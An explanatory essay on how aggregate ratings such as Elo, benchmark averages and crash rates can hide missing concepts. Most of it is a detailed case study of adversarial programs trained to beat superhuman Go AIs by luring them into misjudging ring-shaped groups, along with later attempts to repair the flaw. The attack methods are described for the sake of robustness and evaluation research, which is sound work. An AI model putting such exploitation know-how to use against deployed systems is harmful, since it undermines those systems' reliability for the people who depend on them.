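# Aggregate performance ratings as evidence of conceptual competence

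## What do performance ratings measure, and what is it to have a concept?

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has an estimated rating more than 600 points above the best human player's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program that beats KataGo in most games, using a strategy that amateurs can see through and defeat.

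KataGo's rating is an aggregate rating, meaning one number that summarizes performance over many cases. Go and chess programs have Elo ratings, language models have average scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), and self-driving cars have crash rates per mile. People often infer from a good rating that a system has the basic concepts of its domain. They assume, for example, that a Go program that beats every professional knows when a group of stones is in danger, and that a model that passes mathematics exams knows what addition is. Whether they are right depends on what each rating measures and what it would mean for a machine to have a concept.

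### Elo ratings

The Elo rating takes its name from Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor who devised it for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference D between two players' numbers yields a prediction:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

E is the expected score of the player who is D points ahead, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. D is negative for the player who is behind. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. The expected score combines wins and draws, so 0.75 could describe a player who wins three-quarters of the games and loses the rest, or one who wins half and draws the rest.

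After a game, the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the score the player actually got, and K sets how far a single game can move the rating. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most adults below 2400 points and 10 for players who have reached 2400. (It reads E from a table instead of computing the formula, but at 200 points the two agree.)

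Suppose a player with 1800 points beats one with 2000, and K is 20 for both. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. The gap shrinks from 200 points to 169.6, and the higher-rated player's expected score in a rematch would be 0.73. If the higher-rated player had won, that player would have gained only 4.8 points, and the other would have lost 4.8.

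This calculation uses no information about the moves. A win achieved with a deep plan counts exactly as much as one the opponent gives away in time trouble. A rating is also meaningful only relative to a pool of players, because adding the same amount to everyone's rating leaves every prediction unchanged, as *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratings of unchanged game-playing programs varied significantly when the set of programs under comparison changed, so the paper warns against comparing Elo figures across papers.

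The formula also rests on the assumption that the true chances in a game depend only on the two players' ratings. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) singles out this assumption as crucial and then questions it. The assumption rules out cycles, because if A is rated above B and B above C, the formula has to favour A over C. But KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the program that Wang and colleagues trained, and that program beats KataGo, so no set of three ratings can describe these results.

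The assumption matters even for the claim that KataGo is superhuman by 600 points, because that figure comes from a chain of estimates. Wang and colleagues started with an older program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They assumed that it would beat the strongest living player at least 90% of the time, which puts it about 400 points above that player's rating of 3845. They then used games between programs, with some extrapolation, to estimate KataGo's rating. Without any search, KataGo rated about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits (positions examined in its search) per move, it rated about 4500. That lead of 655 points implies an expected score of 0.98 against the best human. ELF OpenGo's 20 games are the only ones in this chain between a program and people, and the rest relies on ratings carrying over from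 one opponent to the next. There is little reason to doubt that KataGo is stronger than any human in ordinary play, but the estimate of 4500 is less certain than it looks.

### Benchmark averages and crash rates

A benchmark average is simpler. It is the number of questions a system answers correctly, divided by the number of questions. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and so scores 75%. Unlike an Elo rating, this score does not change when other systems enter the comparison. It depends on which questions the test's makers chose and what they accept as a correct answer. Every question counts equally, so the score is 75% whichever five problems the system got wrong.

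A crash rate divides crashes by miles, and both terms need a definition. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to March 2026. The count includes any crash in which any road user was hurt, whoever was at fault. The distance includes only the 220.6 million miles driven with no human driver in charge, so the rate corresponds to roughly 157 crashes. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 863, at Waymo's benchmark rate of 3.91. By the end of June the total had passed 270 million miles, and Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the human benchmark.

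The human crash rate takes more work to calculate than Waymo's. Researchers use police crash records and state estimates of how many miles people drive, as in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo adjusts the human injury count because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because crash rates vary so much by location. The human benchmark is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix.

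An independent study reached the same broad conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The 1.28 may not be comparable with the 0.71, because the two studies may have counted different kinds of crashes, but both show a large advantage over human drivers. However, both rates weight every mile equally, however difficult it was to drive, so a mile along an empty street counts as much as a mile past a school at closing time.

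### What it is to have a concept

*Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* (Silver, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) begins with Emma, a two-and-a-half-year-old girl, counting her crackers: "One, two, three." Her father asks how many she has, and she repeats "one, two, three." He asks her for two crackers, and she hands him all three.

Emma can recite the number words in order and point at a cracker for each. She does not yet know that the last word of the count gives the size of the set, or that "two" applies to sets of exactly two. Children usually work this out at three or four. Psychologists test for it by asking a child to hand over a particular number of objects, a task they call Give-N. Most children can at first reliably give only one object, then one or two, and so on.

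To show her father that she has the concept of two, Emma should be able to do three things. She should tell plates with two crackers from plates with one or three. She should draw inferences, for instance that if she has two crackers and eats one, one is left. And she should be able to do this in cases that are new to her, with buttons, chairs or claps of the hand. Without this last requirement, a child who had rehearsed a routine with crackers would pass. Rehearsal is a much greater worry for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, since its training data may already include most of the obvious test questions.

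Conceptual competence, then, is the ability to handle correctly the whole range of cases that turn on a concept, including unfamiliar ones. This is close to one of the standard philosophical accounts. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe a view on which having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Other philosophers, and most cognitive scientists, hold that a concept is a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language, and that abilities of this sort are what the representation makes possible. (A third camp takes concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings of words.)

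The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Margolis and Laurence relay an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that it may make perfect sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in the program represents that thought. Tests of behaviour bear on the ability. They may also give indirect evidence about representations, but direct evidence requires examining the system's internals.

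Failing a test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Some children who can hand over only two objects on request, in the task called Give-N, do better than chance when an adult shows them two pictures and asks which one has, say, four ducks. Silver and colleagues gave a pointing task of this kind to 143 children and found that they did better when the two sets differed by a larger ratio and when the numbers were small. A child can evidently have enough of a concept to rule out a wildly wrong answer but not enough to produce the right set, and Give-N alone would not detect this partial knowledge.

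A few wrong answers are not enough to show that a concept is missing. Here, a missing concept is a gap that shows up as systematic failure on cases that need the concept and success on matched cases that do not. For example, Emma's father might ask her for all of the crackers, and then for two of them. If she always manages the first request and keeps failing the second, her problem is with number rather than with hearing, attention or willingness to share. If she usually gives the right number, an occasional extra cracker is a slip rather than evidence of a missing concept.

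### Claims about criteria and claims about constructs

Salaudeen and colleagues treat "this program wins games against professionals" and "this program understands Go" as claims about different kinds of thing. The first concerns a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as a win rate or accuracy on the problems in a particular textbook. The second concerns a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which evaluators can't measure directly and have to infer from indicators. Following a long tradition in psychological testing, they hold that validity applies to a particular conclusion drawn from a test's scores rather than to the test itself. The wider the gap between what the test measured and what the claim is about, the more evidence the claim needs.

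The system's score of 75% on 20 Olympiad problems supports the claim that it will do about as well on further Olympiad problems, if the 20 covered the usual ground and the new ones come up under similar conditions. The claim that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook needs evidence that performance on one predicts performance on the other. Such evidence is often available. In Go, *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) reports a tournament between several models in which their Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with their scores on a benchmark called KataGo-Bench-1K, so the benchmark is a decent stand-in for playing the games. The correlation doesn't show that either number measures understanding, since both could miss the same gap.

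A claim that the system reasons mathematically at the level of a human expert is much harder to support. The evaluator would have to show that the problems draw on the various parts of mathematical reasoning, that the scores correlate with scores on other tests of it, and that they do not simply reflect something else, such as memory for published solutions. Salaudeen and colleagues examine the evidence in this way for GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find reasonable support for claims about answering questions of that kind but not for claims about general reasoning, partly because nobody had shown that the test separates reasoning from knowing a lot of science.

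They do not conclude that such scores are useless. If Olympiad accuracy reliably predicts textbook accuracy, people can use it to make that prediction without agreeing on what ability produces the scores.

That agreement may be a long way off. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop, whose organisers included several of the same researchers, where participants showed how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI by where they stood in a room. There was almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system or whether it names a real property of one. Putting "reasoning" in a benchmark's title encourages what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, treating two things as the same because they share a name, which the organisers also warned about.

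Conceptual competence is also a construct, so a score alone is not enough evidence for it. But it is easier to test than "reasoning" or "understanding Go" because it is far narrower. Strong players can identify positions where the outcome depends on whether a surrounded group of stones will live, and a teacher can identify sums that require carrying a digit. An evaluator can collect such cases, vary them, and pair each with a similar case in which the concept makes no difference. KataGo's 4500-point rating doesn't show how it performed on cases like these.

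## How can a high average coexist with a missing concept?

Suppose a language model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 50 of the 1,000 require one concept, such as carrying a digit. The average doesn't show which questions the 20 mistakes were on. In the worst case, all 20 were on questions that require carrying, and the model got only 30 of those 50 right, or 60%.

The same reasoning works for any test. Let S be the average score, f the share of cases that need the concept, c the score on those cases and r the score on the rest. Then

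S = f × c + (1 − f) × r

For a given S, c is lowest when r is highest, and r can't exceed 1. Setting r to 1 and solving for c gives a floor:

c ≥ 1 − (1 − S)/f

With S at 98% and f at 5%, the floor on accuracy for the concept is 60%, as above. With f at 1%, the formula gives a negative number, so the average guarantees nothing about the concept. On a 1,000-question test, the model could miss all ten questions that need the concept and still make ten mistakes on other topics. The average gives no guarantee whenever the concept's share of the questions is no larger than the overall error rate. To guarantee even 90% accuracy on a concept that 1% of the questions need, the average would have to be 99.9%.

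The floor is a worst case, not an estimate. If the 20 mistakes are spread evenly, the model also gets 98% of the carrying questions right, and the average is the same. *TAME* (2026), a paper on systems that improve themselves, gives an example with three categories of task. System A scores 90%, 60% and 30%; system B scores 30%, 90% and 60%; and system C scores 60%, 30% and 90%. All three average 60%, but each does worst in a different category.

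Real leaderboards hide differences of this kind. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 comparisons between 52 models on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since a single language family has far fewer votes.

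### The same flaw in Elo points

A player who scores 76% against an opponent is about 200 Elo points ahead. If one game in a thousand involves a situation the player has no idea how to handle, and the player loses all of those games, the score falls from 76% to about 75.9% and the lead shrinks by 0.7 points. With a K-factor of 10, one ordinary win against this opponent moves the rating by 2.4 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

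Now let the opponent learn about the flaw and start to steer games towards it:

| Share of games with the situation | Player's score | Player's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 200.2 |
| 0.1% | 75.9% | 199.5 |
| 1% | 75.2% | 193.1 |
| 10% | 68.4% | 134.1 |
| 50% | 38% | −85.0 |
| 96% | 3% | −601.5 |

In the last row the opponent wins 97% of the games, and a player who was 200 points ahead is about 600 behind. The player knows as much about the game in every row. Only the frequency of the situation changes, and the opponent controls that.

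So how much the flaw lowers the rating depends on who chooses the cases. In ordinary play, nobody chooses them to expose the flaw, and they may seldom come up. Large rings of stones are rare in normal games of Go, for instance, and a self-driving car may need to drive an enormous number of miles before it meets some situations. An opponent who is looking for the flaw can make such cases come up often.

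### Why one number per player cannot represent a circle

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo, and no set of ratings can represent all three results because ratings put players in a single order. The three systems in *TAME* also form a cycle if the winner of each pair is the system that does better in more categories, since B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

Elo handles such a circle badly. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, so Elo would predict 50% for every pairing even though paper always beats rock. They also analyse a previously known circle among three real Go programs. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one with a policy network (which suggests moves), and the third was a separate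 program called Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the program named first | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of results into a transitive part, which one number per player can express, and a cyclic part, which ratings miss. In a made-up example, a strong program beats an amateur 99% of the time, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 800 points. The amateur beats an adversary (a program trained only to beat one particular opponent) 91% of the time, a lead of 400. The adversary beats the strong program 97% of the time, a lead of 600.

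The transitive part comes from averaging each player's leads over everyone in the group, with a lead of zero over itself:

- strong program: (800 − 600 + 0)/3 = 67
- adversary: (600 − 400 + 0)/3 = 67
- amateur: (400 − 800 + 0)/3 = −133

These ratings place the strong program and the adversary at the same level, with the amateur 200 points below both. That gap implies that the adversary should beat the amateur 76% of the time, but it actually wins 9% of their games.

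The cyclic part is the part of each lead that the ratings don't explain. The strong program leads the amateur by 800, and the ratings explain 200 of that, which leaves 600. The amateur leads the adversary by 400 where the ratings predict a deficit of 200, which also leaves 600. The adversary leads the strong program by 600, and the ratings explain none of it. Each player therefore gains 600 unexplained points against one opponent and loses 600 against the other, and these cancel in the average.

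Fitted Elo ratings work in much the same way. The fit makes each player's predicted total score match their actual total, and many different tables of results have the same totals. When Balduzzi and colleagues gave each player two extra numbers to capture the cyclic part, their measure of prediction error for eight Go programs fell from 0.85 to 0.35.

A follow-up paper by Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proves that a very broad class of two-player games can be split this way. It also warns evaluators of game programs that a player that seems simply worse than another may belong to a circle that nobody has seen in full. Someone who had watched only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better choice. Similarly, before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo, its results made it look simply better than everyone else.

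Circles also make ratings depend on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) that when one number per player cannot reproduce the true win rates, there are always at least two ways of pairing the players that lead to different final ratings. Among the three Go programs, for example, AlphaGo (value) gets the highest rating if AlphaGo (policy) plays both of the others and they never play each other, but the lowest if Zen plays both AlphaGos and they never play each other.

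Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when they don't beat each other in a circle. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) consider three players, one of whom narrowly beats both of the others. Suppose Ann beats both Bob and Carl 55% of the time, while Bob beats Carl 95% of the time. If they all play each other equally often, Ann's average score is 55% and Bob's is 70%, so Elo ranks Bob first, although Ann is the favourite against both opponents. Bertrand and colleagues fix this by giving each player a second number for consistency, meaning how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

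This often matters little for ordinary predictions. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested eight sets of results, from chess, Go and tennis to votes on chatbots, and all eight violated Elo's assumptions. Yet in six of them, Elo and similar one-number systems predicted results better than more flexible models. The flexible models require estimating more numbers, and most pairs of players have met too rarely, if at all, for those estimates to be good.

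The chatbot votes support the same conclusion. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million votes from Arena to check whether one score per model was enough. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. Correcting for this pattern among related models barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

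Chess ratings look especially reliable, because Bertrand and colleagues found no circles among highly rated Lichess players once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. But this evidence mainly covers opponents like those in the data, who were not designed to beat one particular program. A method that predicts well on average can still be badly wrong about a pairing that almost never occurs.

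### Training also works on an average

None of this explains why a system would have a gap in the first place. Part of the answer is that training usually optimises an average too. A developer defines a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the system's outputs are, and the training procedure adjusts the system to reduce the average loss over the training examples. That average has the same form as the test score:

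average loss = f × loss on cases that need the concept + (1 − f) × loss on the rest

If each mistake counts as 1 and one case in a million needs the concept, eliminating every mistake on those cases lowers the average error by at most a millionth. Almost any small improvement on common cases lowers it more.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows the result in a model small enough to examine. The 15 puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square on a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. Bhatia wrote a solving program, ran it on a million random boards, and recorded each solution as a string of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each move, and a full stop to mark the puzzle as solved. Using only these strings, he then trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT,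 to predict the next symbol.

The model solved 99.9% of the 3,000 random boards in a test. It reproduced the solving program's exact moves on 2,996, found a different solution on two, and failed on two. It can't have memorized the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and Bhatia tested the model on boards that were not in its training data.

On a board one move from being solved, the model made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate the errors. More generally, its accuracy was nearly perfect on well-scrambled boards and collapsed on easy ones, the reverse of how people learn the puzzle.

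Only about one random board in three million is easy, meaning within 20 moves of being solved. A training set of a million random boards has a 72% chance of containing no easy ones. Even if the model failed on every easy board, its average over all boards would fall by only about 0.00003 percentage points.

Rarity alone can't explain why the model fails on easy boards, because any particular scrambled board is just as rare, and the model solves those. It learned something from the million examples that carried over to other scrambled boards but not to easy ones.

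This is odder because every solution passes through a board one move from the end. The model must have seen a million of these, and whenever it solves a puzzle, it plays the last move correctly and then stops. But in training, such boards almost always came after a long series of moves. The model seems to have learned when to finish a solution without learning, in general, what a solved board is. This fits the definition of a missing concept, since the model succeeds on scrambled boards but fails when it has to recognise a nearly solved board from the start.

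Go and chess programs often learn by playing against themselves. Balduzzi and colleagues note that this method relies on the assumption that a version that beats the previous one will also beat all the earlier ones. In a game where A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, a program can get better against one opponent while getting worse against another. And if a program doesn't understand some situation, its copy probably doesn't either, so neither is likely to exploit the other's mistake.

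### Noise is a different problem

A rating can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to concepts. Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, gives its users Elo-style ratings, and AI developers often report one for their models. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its model R1, but a later report listed 1,530 for the same version.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, looked for causes of such differences. They collected 37 contests from 2025 and ran experiments with five models on eight of them, using the results of the people who had taken part as the competition. Three things moved the ratings a lot:

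- **The order of submissions.** Codeforces penalises wrong attempts that come before a right one. If a model generates several programs for a problem, an evaluator can submit a correct one first or last. This changed one model's rating in a contest by 394 points.
- **The choice of contest.** DeepSeek v3.1 rated 2,070 in contests from the second division and 948 in the fourth, which has easier problems and weaker participants.
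- **Chance.** MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 on its first run through the contests and 1,483 on its third. In one contest, the difference between solving one problem and solving none was worth 1,348 points to DeepSeek v3.1.

A rating also depends on the formula used to calculate it. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on contests from another site, AtCoder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost identical average performances, 833 and 832, but their AtCoder ratings were 1,197 and 1,373. Imajuku and colleagues recommend using the plain average for AI systems, because a single exceptional result can inflate the rating.

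These are good reasons to distrust a comparison between two published ratings, but they are not evidence that a model lacks a concept. MiniMax-M2's conceptual competence in programming presumably didn't decline between its first and third runs. Evaluators can control most of this variation by fixing the contests and the order of submissions and averaging over many runs.

Adding questions makes a score more precise, but a concept can still be missing. With 1,000 questions, a score of 98% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.4 percentage points, and with 100,000 questions it is about 0.04. In both cases, if 5% of the questions need a particular concept, accuracy on those questions could be as low as about 60%. If Bhatia had tested his model on three million random boards instead of 3,000, he would have got a very precise score of about 99.9%. On average,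 only one of those boards would have been easy, and the model's failure on it would have looked like a slip.

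## What did superhuman Go programs get wrong about surrounded stones?

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. A group is one or more chains that survive or die together. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning the opponent can never capture it, because they would have to fill both points at once. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is usually dead, and players often leave it on the board because they can capture it whenever they need to. The exception is a race between two surrounded groups, where the side that fills the other's liberties first wins.

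Amateurs learn early to judge which groups are alive, and KataGo evaluates this well enough to beat professionals. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that wins by creating a kind of group that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

### How the attack works

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo examined 1,600 positions per move. The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which looked dead by normal standards. The adversary played most of its other stones near the edges, and KataGo took control of the centre.

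At move 74 the adversary began using the dead-looking stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, it induced KataGo to build a chain around them that closed into a ring, called a cyclic group. The adversary also surrounded this ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. According to the expert, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a way. KataGo instead played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

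In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often falls sharply only one move before it. By then it is too late to save the ring. In a sample of 25 games, the last chance to avoid defeat came an average of about six moves before the capture.

### How the adversary learned it

The adversary trained by playing against a fixed version of KataGo, whereas KataGo had trained by playing against itself. The adversary learned only from its own side of the games, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access, meaning they could feed any position into the network and read the output, but the attack didn't use the network's internal weights. In the games themselves, the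 adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

The adversary began as a random network that would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. They then gradually let KataGo search more. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

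Rings were not the first flaw they found. An earlier adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too soon and so end the game while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, trained a new adversary against the patched program, and got the cyclic attack. It also works against KataGo without the patch:

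| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are rough, since 50 games leave a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way. But ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary used only 600.

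More search corrected some of these mistakes but not all. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win and had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. However, the fully trained adversary, which had trained against more search, set traps that took longer to close. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

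### Who can beat whom

The adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, which completes the circle of wins that Elo ratings can't represent. The adversary also may not judge rings reliably. In four of ten losses that the expert examined, it missed a chance to capture the ring, partly because it modeled KataGo as playing without search.

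The expert was Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, who studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the attack, debated whether this is a fair test. One argued that if a computer found a way to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times, it would be doubtful whether a person who then played those moves had really beaten him. The post's author replied that players have always prepared with help from others, and expected that only a very strong player could exploit a flaw in Carlsen's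 play, if the flaw was comprehensible at all.

The second reply matters more for judging conceptual competence. Finding the positions took a lot of computing, but a weak player can see what to do once they are on the board.

The same weakness exists in other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that Wang and colleagues expected to be superhuman. These rates of 6.1% and 3.5% are low, but the adversary was predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing. One of the researchers pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would be rated about 3,245, in the world's top 250. A rating based only on the games against ELF OpenGo would therefore make the adversary look like a professional, although a novice can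 beat it.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand, and other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent. The evidence on Golaxy, another Chinese program, was weaker at that point. A video showed Golaxy misjudging positions containing rings, but that doesn't establish that anyone could steer a game into such a position.

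### Why rings?

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the same discussion. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined the information at a point with information from the points right next to it. Information about a liberty on the far side of a chain had to pass through many layers, one step at a time.

This works well for a straight chain. One running total moves west from the east end, adding each stone's liberties along the way, and another moves east from the west end. At any stone, the two incoming totals plus that stone's own liberties give the total for the chain, after a correction for empty points that touch more than one stone. The method also handles branches, so it works for any chain shaped like a tree.

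A ring of stones has no end from which to start counting liberties. Suppose a network passes a running count from stone to stone around a ring of 20 stones with three liberties in all. The count reaches three after one lap. If it carries no record of where it began, it keeps growing, to six after two laps and nine after three. The network would then treat a ring that is three moves from capture as if it had liberties to spare.

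Wu distinguishes two quantities the network could have learned. One is the number of different empty points next to a chain, which is what the rules of Go refer to. The other is a sum passed from stone to stone. The two are equal for chains without loops but can differ for chains that form a ring. The sum is easier to compute because it doesn't require remembering which points have already been counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a graph and forget to mark the places it has visited.

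Training did little to correct the error because large rings are so rare. Wu estimates that large rings whose group isn't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, but a few layers are enough to recognise them. Because the flaw mattered so rarely, KataGo's rating would have shown little sign of it.

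The best evidence that the ring itself matters comes from Wu's editing test. He took positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring of surrounding stones while keeping the inner group surrounded. Across many positions, this removed the misjudgement, whether most of the surrounding chain's liberties were on the inside or the outside.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on a similar pair of positions, which differed by one stone that closed or broke the ring. Activity was fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (separate streams of numbers) differed sharply. KataGo's later training on positions with rings changed the activity of those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring had. A difference that appears only deep in the network fits the idea that information spreads gradually around the ring, but it doesn't establish that those channels count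 liberties. Wu was only a little over 70% confident that his account was broadly right.

### Three attempts at a repair

More training examples only partly fixed the problem, though they should have fixed it if a shortage of examples was the cause. In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months KataGo judged such positions much better. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

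Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), who included several of the researchers behind the original attack, tested this repair further in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and tried two repairs of their own. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

| Repaired program | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
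| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many stones one move from capture | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The first three rows concern Wu's repair. The adversary behind the 65% result still won 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then found the larger-ring attack, which won 56% of games at the same number of visits. The two figures come from different adversaries, so the increase doesn't show that the extra training made KataGo worse.

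The gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, begins when KataGo has surrounded a group that should die. KataGo then needlessly lets the adversary capture two of its stones. Normally KataGo could take one stone back, but this would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary gets a free move, and the surrounded group survives. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, yet its predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule does. The attack becomes much less effective as KataGo searches more.

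In the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn. KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained on. But the last round's adversary, which trained for longer than the earlier ones, won 42% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

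The researchers trained a separate adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. They started it from an early version that didn't yet use rings, to see whether it would find a different attack, but it ended up attacking rings too. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the project, explains that this adversary builds its rings with bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are usually strong shapes, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect on the other side. The adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits after less than 5% as much training as the KataGo it was attacking. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had some effect.

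For the third repair, the team built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network in which any two parts of the board can exchange information in a single layer. The program trained only on games against itself, so it couldn't have learned the flaw by copying convolutional programs. With 32,768 visits per move, its estimated rating was 3,877, level with the strongest professionals. With twice as many visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

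At 512 visits, this transformer program lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand.

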